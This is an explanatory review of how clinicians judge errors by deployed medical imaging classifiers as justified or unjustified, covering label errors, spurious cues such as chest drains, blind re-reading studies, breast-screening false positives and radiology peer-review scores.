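# Justified and unjustified errors in deployed diagnostic AI: how experts label them and what the labels show

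## What counts as a justified or an unjustified error

A diagnostic classifier is a model that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a diagnosis or a score for one. Hospitals use these models on patients, and the models make some mistakes. Clinicians reviewing these errors can classify an error as justified if the image contains a defensible reason for the wrong answer, and as unjustified if it doesn't or if the model relied on a cue unrelated to the disease. The field has no standard terms for this distinction, and several competing ones are in use.

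Two chest X-rays show the contrast. Reddy's essay on evaluating radiology software, *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, describes a film with borderline markings in the lung tissue, poorly inflated lungs and some blur from movement. The model reports mild pulmonary oedema (a little fluid in the lungs), but the recorded truth is no oedema. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (Maiter, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product on 5,722 routine chest X-rays from Sheffield. The software was meant to find nodules, small rounded shadows that can be early cancers, but on one film it marked the patient's pacemaker. Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right, so each of these errors counts as one wrong case.

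### From a score to a call

Most classifiers output a number, usually between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning disease is more likely. The maker or the hospital then picks a threshold, and any score above it becomes a positive call. A false positive is a positive call on a patient without the disease, and a false negative is a negative call on a patient with it. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot study, one cancer scored 0.449 and another 0.087. A threshold of 0.5 would miss both cancers, and a threshold of 0.4 would catch one. A threshold low enough to catch the other would probably also flag many healthy patients.

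Calling an output wrong requires a reference standard, the result agreed to be the truth. In Sheffield, this was the diagnosis of the hospital's lung cancer team, which found 92 cancers. The software produced 943 false positives and 34 false negatives against that standard, an accuracy of about 83%. Cancer was so rare that software that never flagged anything would have scored about 98%, which is one reason to distrust accuracy as a summary. Other commercial nodule systems also produce many false positives. Two systems in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* averaged 5.28 and 7.97 per scan, compared with 1.61 and 3.56 for two radiologists.

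### The two definitions

An error is justified if the image contains a reason for it that a competent clinician would accept. It is unjustified if the image contains no such reason, or if a spurious cue produced the error. A spurious cue is a feature that was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but is not evidence of it, such as a ruler beside a mole. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) lists chest drains, wires, image borders and burned-in text among the possible spurious cues for a collapsed lung.

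The oedema film fits the definition of a justified error well, because radiologists disagree about such films and might have made the same error. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had American radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. Their preliminary data showed so much disagreement between "mild" and "no" oedema that they decided to count only moderate oedema or worse. Even then, agreement between two individual readers was 0.23 on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement. Duggan and colleagues attribute this to subjective thresholds, since readers differ over how much change is enough to count.

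The pacemaker is easy too. It is a metal device with wires attached, and no radiologist would take it for a nodule. (Nothing suggests that pacemakers went with cancer in the software's training data, so the error is unjustified for want of a reason, without any spurious cue.)

Most errors fall between those two films. In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, a consultant radiologist traced common false positives to shadows from the nipple, the shoulder blade and blood vessels seen end-on. These shadows look somewhat like nodules, but the likeness may not be enough to justify the errors. In Sheffield, normal or variant anatomy accounted for 69.9% of the false positives, and some of it, such as the ends of the first ribs, was anatomy that radiologists dismiss easily. The radiologists who originally reported those films called only 7.8% of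 them abnormal.

Whether an error is justified also depends on who counts as competent. A model in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* mistook children's growth plates, the normal gaps where bone is still forming, for fractures, with confidence scores above 0.73. A junior radiologist and an emergency physician, working without the model, also mistook normal features of growing bone for fractures. A specialist in children's imaging would presumably do so less often. The same error could therefore be justified by the standard of an emergency department at night but not by that of a children's hospital. Readers can learn little from a label unless the reviewers state which standard they used.

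### The picture and the model

The definitions combine two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a feature of the image would make the same mistake excusable in a competent reader, which clinicians can judge by looking at the image. The second is whether the model used that feature. Answering that requires evidence about the model, which the image alone can't provide.

A pneumothorax classifier shows how the answers can differ. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. The usual treatment for a large one is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The classifier had largely learned to detect the drain. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), a framework for investigating the errors of medical AI, reports that the model's AUC was 0.94 on films with drains and 0.77 on films without.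 AUC is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.

Suppose the model misses a small pneumothorax in a patient who has no drain yet. A radiologist reviewing the film sees a faint line at the top of the lung, easy to overlook, and calls the miss understandable. The radiologist is right about the film, but the faintness of the line may have had nothing to do with the miss. The model might have given a low score to a much more obvious collapse if no drain was visible.

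The opposite mismatch can also occur. In the mammogram with the score of 0.087, 62.9% of the human readers found the cancer, so the difficulty of the image does little to justify missing it. Yet the saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most influenced the output, overlapped the lesion. If the map is accurate, the model responded to the right part of the breast but still produced a low score.

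The drain example also shows that the definitions overlap. The missed pneumothorax counts as justified because the image contains a reason for the error, and as unjustified because a spurious cue produced it. It seems best to classify an error by its cause when the cause is known. Otherwise, "justified" can only mean that a human reader could be excused for making the same error on that image.

Reviewers are unlikely to guess some of these causes. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines one attention head in a chest X-ray model, a component that sets how much weight each patch of the image gets at one step of the computation. On a film with the text "D CLINO" in a corner, this head put 0.346 of its weight on that corner patch, 68 times an even share, and almost none on the lungs. It behaved similarly on 123 of 200 films. One head is a small part of a model, and heavy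 weight on a corner does not prove that the final output depended on that corner. Still, a radiologist who studied only the lungs on those films would have no reason to suspect the lettering.

### Four combinations

Once the basis of an output is a separate matter from its correctness, there are four possible cases. With the examples so far, and one addition, they look like this:

| | Sound basis | Unsound basis |
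|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The model finds a pneumothorax from the edge of the collapsed lung | The model finds a pneumothorax from the chest drain |
| **Wrong answer** | The model responds to borderline lung markings and returns mild oedema | The model reports a pneumothorax because a drain is still in place after the lung has re-expanded |

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022) presents much the same grid, called the "Reasonability Matrix", and uses attention maps to judge soundness. Attention is reasonable if it falls on features that belong to the task, and unreasonable if a non-trivial amount falls on the surroundings. This makes the grid easy to fill in, but it assumes that the maps show what drove the output.

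Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the cases in the top right cell. The Sheffield study contains a very literal example. A patient with a pacemaker had a cancerous nodule near the root of the left lung. The software correctly flagged the film as suspicious but put its marker on the pacemaker. Maiter and colleagues had decided in advance to check where the markers fell, and they counted the film as a missed cancer. If they had compared only the yes-or-no outputs with the diagnoses, they would have counted it as a success.

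Tests of general-purpose models suggest that correct answers to questions about medical images can often be reached without the image, though these systems are not diagnostic classifiers in the narrow sense. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports scores between 61% and 68% for three leading models of that year on questions that need the picture. With the picture removed, the models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that, for every pairing of model and benchmark it tested, accuracy without any image was larger than the gain from adding one. Such results mean that a correct answer is poor evidence of how the model reached it, though Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *MedQA-MM* that they do not mean the models never use images.

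"Sound" is also a problematic term, since it usually means a basis that a clinician can recognise. A thoracic radiologist re-read the films for all 92 Sheffield cancers and could see an abnormality on 75. The published sensitivities imply that the software had correctly marked five of the other 17. It may have marked the right places by luck, since it produced many markers. Or it may have detected something real that the radiologist could not see, in which case neither column of the table fits well.

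### Errors and failure modes in the medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues count the top right cell as error. They define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, and they extend the definition to correct outputs where the algorithm "is clearly informed by a flawed decision-making process". They reason that a flawed process indicates a high risk of future errors, so it deserves similar caution now. The drain model is an example. Clinicians put the drain in after they have found the pneumothorax, so the patients without one are largely those who still need the diagnosis, and the model performs worst on their films. Many of its correct answers would be for patients already under treatment.

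Under the wider definition, nobody can count such errors from outputs alone, because someone has to show that the process was flawed. The word "clearly" also leaves room for disagreement about how much evidence is enough.

The audit also distinguishes an error, which can happen once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. Errors from a failure mode recur and often have similar consequences. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hip fracture detector that was wrong on 2.5% of cases overall but on 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints, such as bones deformed by Paget's disease.

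Whether an error is justified does not determine whether it will recur. A radiologist might well forgive each individual mistake on a badly deformed hip, but a detector that keeps making them would still be useless for patients with deformed hips. A bizarre error, on the other hand, may never happen again.

### Rival wordings

Reddy uses the phrases "wrong for the right reasons" and "right for the wrong reasons". The oedema film is an example of the first because human readers could reasonably disagree about it. But that is a fact about the film and doesn't establish what the model responded to, so the words "right reasons" claim more than the example supports. For the second phrase, Reddy uses a different kind of evidence, a saliency map centred on rib margins or devices, which is about the model.

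Other writers sort errors without looking at the images. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, call an error "human-like" when the wrong diagnosis and the true one belong to the same broad group, benign or malignant, and "non-human" when they do not. Of 314 errors by a skin lesion classifier, 220 counted as non-human, including 67 malignant lesions that the model called benign. A melanoma called benign gets this label even if it would fool most dermatologists. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that humans make some of these errors too, and that sorting by outcome does not fully capture how a model decides. Their *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) uses the same grouping and treats errors within a group as acceptable, attributing them to "visual ambiguity". That term suggests that somebody judged the image ambiguous, but the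 label depends only on the two diagnoses.

The term "strange error" comes from philosophy. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error strange only if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and the answer strikes them as radically wrong. Their medical example is a model with hundreds of possible labels that diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis. They doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis can be radically wrong. On that view, a pneumothorax diagnosis based entirely on a chest drain might be unjustified without being strange.

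Two other wordings match the distinction between justified and unjustified errors only loosely. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of software for detecting bleeding in the skull, describes false positives as "often easily dismissible by human readers". Many unjustified false positives fit that description, but a missed bleed can't, because it gives the reader nothing to dismiss. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which concerns a system that answers questions from patients' written records, has a category called "acceptable or ambiguous" for cases where the system's answer and the reference answer were both defensible. It is unclear that the system was wrong in those cases, whereas a justified error is still an error.

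### Justification and severity

How excusable an error is is a separate question from how much harm it does. The Sheffield software missed 34 cancers, and in 22 of them the abnormality was visible on the film. In the other 12, the radiologist who looked again could not see it, even knowing that the patient had cancer. Judged by the image alone, those 12 misses are about as excusable as a miss can be, but each patient still had a lung cancer that the software had not flagged.

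The marked pacemaker is a worse error by the standard of justification, but it may take up only two seconds of a radiologist's time. The harm depends on what happens after the film is flagged. If every flagged film led automatically to a CT scan, the patient with the pacemaker would get a dose of radiation and an anxious wait. Maiter and colleagues calculated that this policy would have led to 999 scans, while the radiologists' own reports would have led to 171 and found slightly more of the cancers.

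Schemes that sort errors by diagnosis group don't separate how serious an error is from whether it was justified, because an error that crosses from malignant to benign is treated as serious and, by definition, unjustified. The myeloma study separates the two. It defines an error as clinically significant if a clinician who relied on the wrong answer would be expected to manage the patient differently, a test that can be applied without deciding whether the mistake was understandable.

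## Checking whether the model was wrong and whether doctors err on the same image

An apparent error occurs when the model's output differs from the recorded label. Reviewers have to check whether the label is right before they can call the error justified or unjustified. If it is right, they can ask clinicians who haven't seen the answer to diagnose the same image, since a mistake that good clinicians also make is easier to excuse. Neither check requires access to the model's internals.

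### How many apparent errors are label errors

Take a yes-or-no diagnosis, a model that is wrong on 5% of cases, and labels that are wrong on 3%. Suppose the mistakes are independent, so that a wrong label is no more likely on a case where the model is wrong. With only two possible answers, the output and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

- The model is wrong and the label is right in 0.05 × 0.97 = 4.85% of cases.
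- The model is right and the label is wrong in 0.95 × 0.03 = 2.85% of cases.

Together these make an apparent error rate of 7.7%, and 37% of the apparent errors (2.85/7.7) are label errors. A hospital that sent 100 apparent errors to a panel without checking the labels would ask the panel to explain about 37 mistakes that the model didn't make. In another 0.15% of cases, the model and the label are both wrong, but these cases count as successes because there is only one possible wrong answer and so the two match.

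As models improve, label errors make up a larger share of apparent errors. If the model were wrong on 1% of cases and the labels were no better than before, 3.94% of cases would be apparent errors, and 75% of those would be label errors.

Independence is a convenient assumption, but often a poor one. If q is the percentage of cases in which the model and the label are both wrong, then apparent errors make up 8 − 2q percent of cases and label errors make up 3 − q percent. For 10,000 cases, with the same overall error rates of 5% and 3%, this gives:

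| Both wrong (hidden) | Model alone wrong | Label alone wrong | Apparent errors | Share that are label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent) | 485 | 285 | 770 | 37% |
| 100 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 33% |
| 200 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| 300 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

So correlation makes an apparent error more likely to be real, because fewer of the apparent errors are label errors, but it also hides more of the model's real mistakes. In the third row, the model appears to be wrong on 4% of cases but is actually wrong on 5%.

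One cause of correlation is that some images are hard for both the model and the labelers. Suppose a tenth of the images are hard, and the model is wrong on 32% of them and the labels on 21%. On the rest, the rates are 2% and 1%. The overall rates are still 5% and 3%. Label errors fall only slightly, to 35% of apparent errors, but hidden errors rise from 15 to 69 in 10,000. Training is a stronger cause. A model that learns from labels with a systematic mistake can learn the mistake, and if the test labels come from the same process, the model will score higher for repeating it.

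Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found signs that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors in collections of everyday images more than smaller ones do. The larger networks therefore scored better on the mislabelled examples until the labels were corrected.

### Where wrong labels come from

A 3% label error rate is plausible. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used non-medical test sets of images, text and audio. They used a model's predicted probabilities to flag suspicious labels, and five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the largest sets. On average, the workers rejected only 51% of the flagged labels, so a model's confident disagreement with a label is a reason to check the label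 before changing it.

Some labels come from software that reads radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report on a patient with Hodgkin's lymphoma and a fever. The radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software missed the negation and labelled the film as pneumonia. A test using this label would mark a model wrong for correctly returning "no pneumonia". Rafferty and Rajan also asked two board-certified radiologists whether they agreed with a sample of labels from two datasets labelled this way, and the radiologists disagreed substantially.

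A hospital that checks its software against its own reports avoids the misread negations but still treats the radiologists' mistakes as correct. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a Stockholm study of software for detecting bleeding in the skull, the first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee, missed 24 of 176 bleeds. The best of the three products flagged 17 of those 24. If the hospital had taken the first report as the truth, it would have counted all 17 as false positives. The product also produced 39 real false positives, so at least 30% of its apparent false positives would have been label errors.

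The Stockholm researchers avoided this by re-reading all 385 scans that any radiologist or product had called positive or inconclusive. They did not re-read the other 3,517, which two radiologists and three products had all called clear. A bleed that all five missed would still be labelled clear in the data. Such bleeds belong in the hidden cell of the table above, and re-reading only the disagreements can't find them.

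For some images, more checking won't settle the label. If three of five radiologists call a heart enlarged and two don't, the majority label is "enlarged", but another five might vote the other way. If each radiologist independently has a 60% chance of saying "enlarged", a new panel of five would reach the opposite majority about 32% of the time.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, use this kind of model to work out how well an expert could score. If a fraction p of experts agree with the majority label, another expert should match it about that often. On a three-to-two split that is 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. They tested the prediction on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford that five radiologists had labelled and three others had read. The three others averaged 95% accuracy where the five were unanimous and 63%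 where they split three to two.

Scores on cases where experts disagree are therefore a poor measure of competence. In detecting enlarged hearts, Gemini 3, a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced, trailed the radiologists by only 0.02 overall on the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive calls that were right. On films with a unanimous label, the gap was 0.35. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. This would also help reviewers of errors, because an apparent error on a film that split the experts three to two is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

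### Seven apparent errors on skin slides

Petzold, Wessely and colleagues (2025) reviewed each of a model's apparent errors in *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*. The model classifies digitised microscope slides of skin as either squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, or an ordinary wart, which can look alike, especially in small or shallow samples. Its diagnosis differed from the recorded one on seven of 73 test slides. Six dermatopathologists, specialists in reading skin under the microscope, independently diagnosed all 73 slides.

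| Recorded diagnosis | Model's output and confidence | Dermatopathologists who sided with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Wart, 99.7% | 6 of 6 |
| Wart | Cancer, 96.9% | 3 of 6 |
| Cancer (three slides) | Wart, 74.5%, 84.9% and 89.9% | 2 or 3 of 6 on each |
| Cancer | Wart, 59.3% | 1 of 6 |
| Cancer | Wart, 99.9% | 1 of 6 |

The most likely explanation for the slide in the top row is that its label was wrong. The slide in the bottom row is probably a real error by the model, although the reviewers noted that the cut had caught the lesion at an angle and that the laboratory needed to cut further sections. The model's confidence was nearly the same for both slides (99.7% and 99.9%), so it didn't help tell them apart. The other five slides are harder to classify. The experts split evenly on some of them, so a panel can't determine whether the model was wrong, let alone whether the error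 was justified.

Even a vote of six to none does not prove what a lesion was. The panel did not know the patient's age or sex or the lesion's location on the body, as the original pathologists did, and Petzold and colleagues had no data on patients' later outcomes. They suggest that the original labels might lean towards cancer, because a pathologist who is unsure in routine work may prefer that diagnosis to the worse error of missing a cancer. On four of the slides with a recorded cancer, most of the panel favoured a wart.

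Petzold and colleagues then scored the model again, using the panel's majority diagnosis as the truth and leaving out the five slides on which the panel was evenly split. Accuracy on cancers rose from 82.4% to 85.2%, but accuracy on warts fell from 97.4% to 95.1%. The only recorded wart that the model had called cancer was among the slides left out. The new errors on warts must therefore be slides recorded as cancer that the model also called cancer but most of the panel called warts. The researchers could find these errors only because the panel had read every slide, including those the model had apparently got right.

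After the rescoring, all of the model's remaining errors were on the 30 of 73 slides where at least one of the six dermatopathologists had dissented from the majority. One dissenter is a lenient criterion for calling a slide difficult, but the errors would very rarely all fall among those 30 slides by chance alone.

### Blind re-reading of images that five models missed

The panel's votes helped check the labels and also showed how hard each slide was. Blind re-reading is meant to measure this difficulty. Clinicians diagnose a case without seeing the model's output or the true answer, and the measure is how many of them make the same mistake as the model. Reviewers using a rubric instead judge whether the mistake looks excusable.

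Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, did this for skin lesions. They used ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface. Each image is labeled with one of eight diagnoses. The researchers trained five neural network architectures: ResNeXt-50, ResNet-152 and three sizes of EfficientNet (B4, B5 and B6). They divided the images into five parts, trained each architecture on four parts and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. This produced 25 models and gave every image five diagnoses from models that had not trained on it. They classed an image as difficult if all five diagnoses were wrong, which was the case for 823 images.

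Five models will miss some of the same images by chance. To estimate how many, Cino and colleagues used a permutation test. They kept each model's total number of errors fixed, shuffled which images the errors fell on, and counted the images that all five models missed. Over 100,000 shuffles, the count was usually between 0 and 3, and it never came close to the observed 823.

So the errors cluster on particular images, but the test doesn't show why. The images might be hard to read. The labels might be wrong, in which case five good models would all appear to miss the same image. Or the models might share a flaw, since all five are convolutional networks that learned from the same collection.

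To separate these explanations, six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 control images that all five models had got right. The images appeared in random order without the true diagnosis. The dermatologists could enlarge them and see some data about the patient. They chose from a list of conditions or picked "Other" if they were unsure. Cino and colleagues then compared the majority diagnosis with the truth, leaving out images without a usable majority:

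| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a usable majority diagnosis | 152 of 190 | 74 of 80 |
| Majority diagnosis correct | 45 (29.6%) | 49 (66.2%) |
| Agreement with the truth (Cohen's kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. On the difficult images, melanoma was the most common true diagnosis and also the most common answer, so randomly pairing answers with images would produce 23.1% matches. The dermatologists' 29.6% is only slightly higher, which gives a kappa of (0.296 − 0.231)/(1 − 0.231) = 0.08. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

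The difference between the groups is large, and the missing images probably make it look smaller than it was. A fifth of the difficult images dropped out, compared with 6 of the 80 controls, and images on which six experts can't form a majority are likely to be among the hardest.

The difficult group had many more melanomas, but the mix of diseases doesn't explain the difference, because the dermatologists did worse on all eight diagnoses. They recognised 9 of 10 melanomas among the controls and 31 of 58 among the difficult images. For basal cell carcinoma, the figures were 5 of 8 and 0 of 14.

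Wrong labels could explain some of it. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the labels for only 254 of the difficult images, but for 245 of these a laboratory had examined the tissue. That makes wrong labels less likely, although pathologists also disagree, as the skin slides show. Perhaps better evidence is that the dermatologists agreed with one another less on the difficult images than on the controls. If the labels were the main problem, the dermatologists should have agreed with one another and differed from the label, as the six dermatopathologists did on the slide in the top row.

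Cino and colleagues name image quality as a primary cause of the failures. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because the images were blurred or otherwise poor, and such images were more common in the difficult group. But the researchers removed the poor images from that group before comparing diagnoses, so the blur that the dermatologists noticed can't have lowered kappa to 0.08. Milder blur might have contributed. Elsewhere, the researchers say that image quality only partly explains the difficulty and that the cause of the shared errors is an open question, which fits their numbers better.

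They also tried to detect blurred images automatically, with a filter that measured how much fine detail each image contained. One setting removed 61% of the images that the dermatologists had called blurred and 26% of the good ones. A stricter setting removed 83% of the blurred images and 37% of the good ones. A hospital could hardly accept losing a quarter of its usable photographs, so the filter seems more useful for sending images to a person for review than for discarding them.

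This study is good evidence that images hard for these models tend to be hard for dermatologists too, but it doesn't show that every error was justified. On 45 of the 152 images, most dermatologists were right and all five models were wrong, and 31 of those 45 were melanomas. Images that all five models miss are also likely to be harder than those a single deployed model misses.

In an earlier trial by Han and colleagues, physicians were less accurate on images that the AI had misclassified. Cino and colleagues also conclude that the AI's bad advice may not be the cause, because the images might have been hard enough that the physicians would have done badly anyway. A blind reading of the same images gives the baseline needed to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the images.

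### Errors on films that radiologists find easy

An older study of X-rays suggests the opposite. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) compared Smarturgences, a commercial product then in use at more than ten European institutions, with 26 radiologists who had recently passed the British specialist examination. The product and the radiologists were given the same 300 films, taken from ten mock versions of the examination's rapid reporting test, which allows 35 minutes for 30 films. Two consultants had verified the answers, using follow-up imaging where available.

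The software misread 14 of the 148 films that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly. One of the 14 showed a child's normal shoulder. The software marked a fracture of the upper arm, while all 26 radiologists called the film normal. The software also misread 10 of the 20 films that most of the radiologists misread.

The software's error rate was 50% on the hard films and 9% on the easy ones, so difficulty for radiologists predicted difficulty for the software. But there were far more easy films than hard ones. Of the software's 53 errors on films it could process, 14 were on easy films, which nearly every radiologist read correctly, and only 10 were on hard films, which most of them misread. The rest were on films in between. A hospital's radiologists reviewing these errors would therefore have seen more baffling mistakes than understandable ones.

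Newer products show a similar pattern. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, a 2026 study of software that looks for neck fractures on CT, two radiologists disagreed on 25 of about 325 scans. The software was wrong on 10 of those 25 (40%) and on about 6% of the others. But 19 of its 29 errors were on scans where the radiologists agreed.

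*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 paper on children with brittle bones, lists 86 instances in which at least five radiologists contradicted the software. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 in which the software had missed a fracture. This shows that fracture software was still making errors in 2025 that most radiologists didn't make. The list doesn't show what share of all the software's errors were on easy images, because it leaves out the errors that the radiologists also made.

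An image that is hard for people isn't always hard for software. In the mock examinations, all 26 radiologists missed a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, that the software found. All 26 also missed a defect in the surface of an ankle bone, and so did the software. By the standard of blind re-reading, the software's error on the ankle is fully excusable. But the radiologists were working fast and without clinical information, and some of them might have seen the defect with more time. A blind reading measures how hard an image is under the conditions of that reading, so they should resemble the conditions in which the hospital uses the software.

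### Shared false positives in breast screening

False positives from screening allow a finer comparison, because radiologists and software both mark the suspicious area. Shahrvini, Wood and colleagues compared the two in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Radiologist False Positives on Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Examinations* (2025). Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that builds up a layered picture of the breast. They ran Transpara, a commercial product, on 3,183 screening examinations from 2013 to 2017 that radiologists had already read without AI. They counted an examination as a false positive if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis within a year but the software had rated the examination as elevated risk or the radiologist had marked it for further assessment.

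According to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*, 233 examinations were false positives for the software alone, 237 for the radiologists alone, and 71 for both, for totals of 304 and 308. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 304 × 308 / 3,183, or about 29 examinations. The actual overlap was about 2.4 times that, so some examinations did tend to mislead both. But the radiologists had passed 77% of the software's false positives as clear.

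One radiologist's reading is a rough test of difficulty. Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives*, notes that the researchers did not assess how much radiologists would agree. A second radiologist might have called back some of the 233 women the first one cleared.

The software and the radiologists also tended to flag different things. Harmless calcium deposits made up 40% of the findings that only the software flagged, and changes left by earlier surgery made up 12%. Masses were the largest group among the findings that only the radiologists flagged, at 47%. Women with a software-only false positive were less likely to have dense breasts than women with a radiologist-only one (24% versus 57%) and more likely to have had breast surgery (37% versus 11%).

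Some of this may come from radiologists having information that the software lacks. Shahrvini and colleagues suggest that the software should take earlier examinations into account, so that it can assess whether a finding is stable. A radiologist who can see that a scar or a calcium deposit hasn't changed for years has a good reason to ignore it. Marking it might seem more reasonable to someone who saw only the one image.

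### What shared difficulty proves

If competent clinicians reading the image blind make the same mistake as the model, the image is hard, at least under those conditions. The model may still have erred for a different reason, as with the faint pneumothorax.

In the breast screening study, Hall reports that 71 examinations were false positives for both the software and the radiologist, but the two had flagged a finding in common on only 46. On the other 25, they gave the same wrong answer because of different marks on the image. Comparing only the yes-or-no results would have counted all 71 as shared errors.

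When the software and the radiologist marked the same place, there was more often an abnormality there. Doctors biopsied 18 of these matching findings, and 44% were high-risk lesions, which are not cancer but can make it more likely. In those cases, a false positive seems like a reasonable response to the image. Even so, the software and the radiologist may have responded to different features of the same place.

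A yes-or-no diagnosis can be wrong in only one way, so agreement on the wrong answer is weak evidence of a common cause. With eight possible diagnoses, as in the skin lesion study, researchers can learn more by checking whether a model and most dermatologists chose the same wrong one, such as calling a melanoma a harmless mole. The kappa of 0.08 doesn't measure this, because it compares the dermatologists' answers with the truth, not the models' answers.

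If nearly every clinician reads an image correctly, the model's error can't be excused by the image's difficulty, but a spurious cue didn't necessarily cause it. One of the 14 easy films in the mock examinations showed Paget's disease, and 25 of the 26 radiologists recognised it. The software passed the film as normal because its makers had never trained it to detect the disease.

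## How clinical reviewers label an error

Blind re-reading shows how many clinicians make the same mistake as the model. Turning that count into a label requires an informed review, in which clinicians examine the image knowing both the model's output and the true answer, then decide whether the mistake was excusable. Radiologists have long reviewed each other's reports this way, and the rating scales they use and the difficulties they face also apply to reviewing software errors.

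### Grading a colleague's miss

RADPEER is the American College of Radiology's peer review programme. A radiologist re-reads an examination that a colleague has already reported and scores the colleague's report. The American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* gives five scores:

| Score | Definition | Clinical significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Concur with interpretation" | |
| 2a | "Discrepancy in interpretation / not ordinarily expected to be made (understandable miss)" | Unlikely |
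| 2b | As 2a | Likely |
| 3a | "Discrepancy in interpretation / should be made most of the time" | Unlikely |
| 3b | As 3a | Likely |

The phrase "should be made most of the time" refers to the correct diagnosis, not the error, so a 3 is a worse mark than a 2. A 2 corresponds roughly to a justified error and a 3 to an unjustified one, while the letter records severity separately. The match is inexact because the scale compares a report with what colleagues usually manage, and it has no score for an answer that came from a spurious cue.

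The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER User Instructions* add examples of both misses and false positives ("overcalls"). Missing a 5 mm pneumothorax at the top of the lung on an overexposed portable film is a 2a. Missing a small bleed around the tentorium, a fold of membrane above the cerebellum, is a 2b, but missing a small bleed of the same type on a brain CT is a 3b in an example that mentions no awkward location.

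Two of the false positives are especially relevant to software. A radiologist who calls a woman back because of early calcification in the blood vessels of her breast gets a 2b, while one who mistakes a newborn's skin fold for a pneumothorax gets a 3b. Something harmless looked like disease in both cases, but resemblance alone doesn't excuse an error. Reviewers also have to decide whether a competent reader would have recognized the finding as harmless.

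In the skin fold example, a doctor then put a chest tube into the baby. That consequence should affect only the letter, but a reviewer who knows about the tube may find it harder to call the mistake understandable. Reviewers of software errors often know what happened to the patient.

The programme holds back any case that a reviewer scores 2b, 3a or 3b until a department chair or committee has looked at it, and they can change the score. The only errors that don't get this second review are understandable misses that are unlikely to matter.

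### Cancers found between screening rounds

Breast screening has a similar practice. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Reviewers go back to the screening mammogram to see whether the cancer was already visible. *True and missed interval cancer*, a study of 1,010 such cancers in Norway, used four classes:

- **True:** no findings on the earlier screening mammogram.
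- **Occult:** no findings at screening or at diagnosis.
- **Minimal signs:** minor or non-specific findings at screening.
- **Missed:** obvious findings at screening.

The minimal-signs class is the closest to a justified miss. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* defines it as a cancer visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed. True interval cancers and occult cancers are excusable because there was nothing to find on the screening image.

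The number of cancers labeled as missed rather than as minimal signs can change a lot with the classification used, even when the images are the same. *Reclassification of interval cancers and implications for disclosure of audit* compares an old and a new classification of 470 cancers. The class for suspicious features or false negatives shrank from 54 cancers under the old classification to 20 under the new one. The other 34 moved to the class for uncertain or minimal signs, which grew from 96 to 130. The numbers in the other classes did not change.

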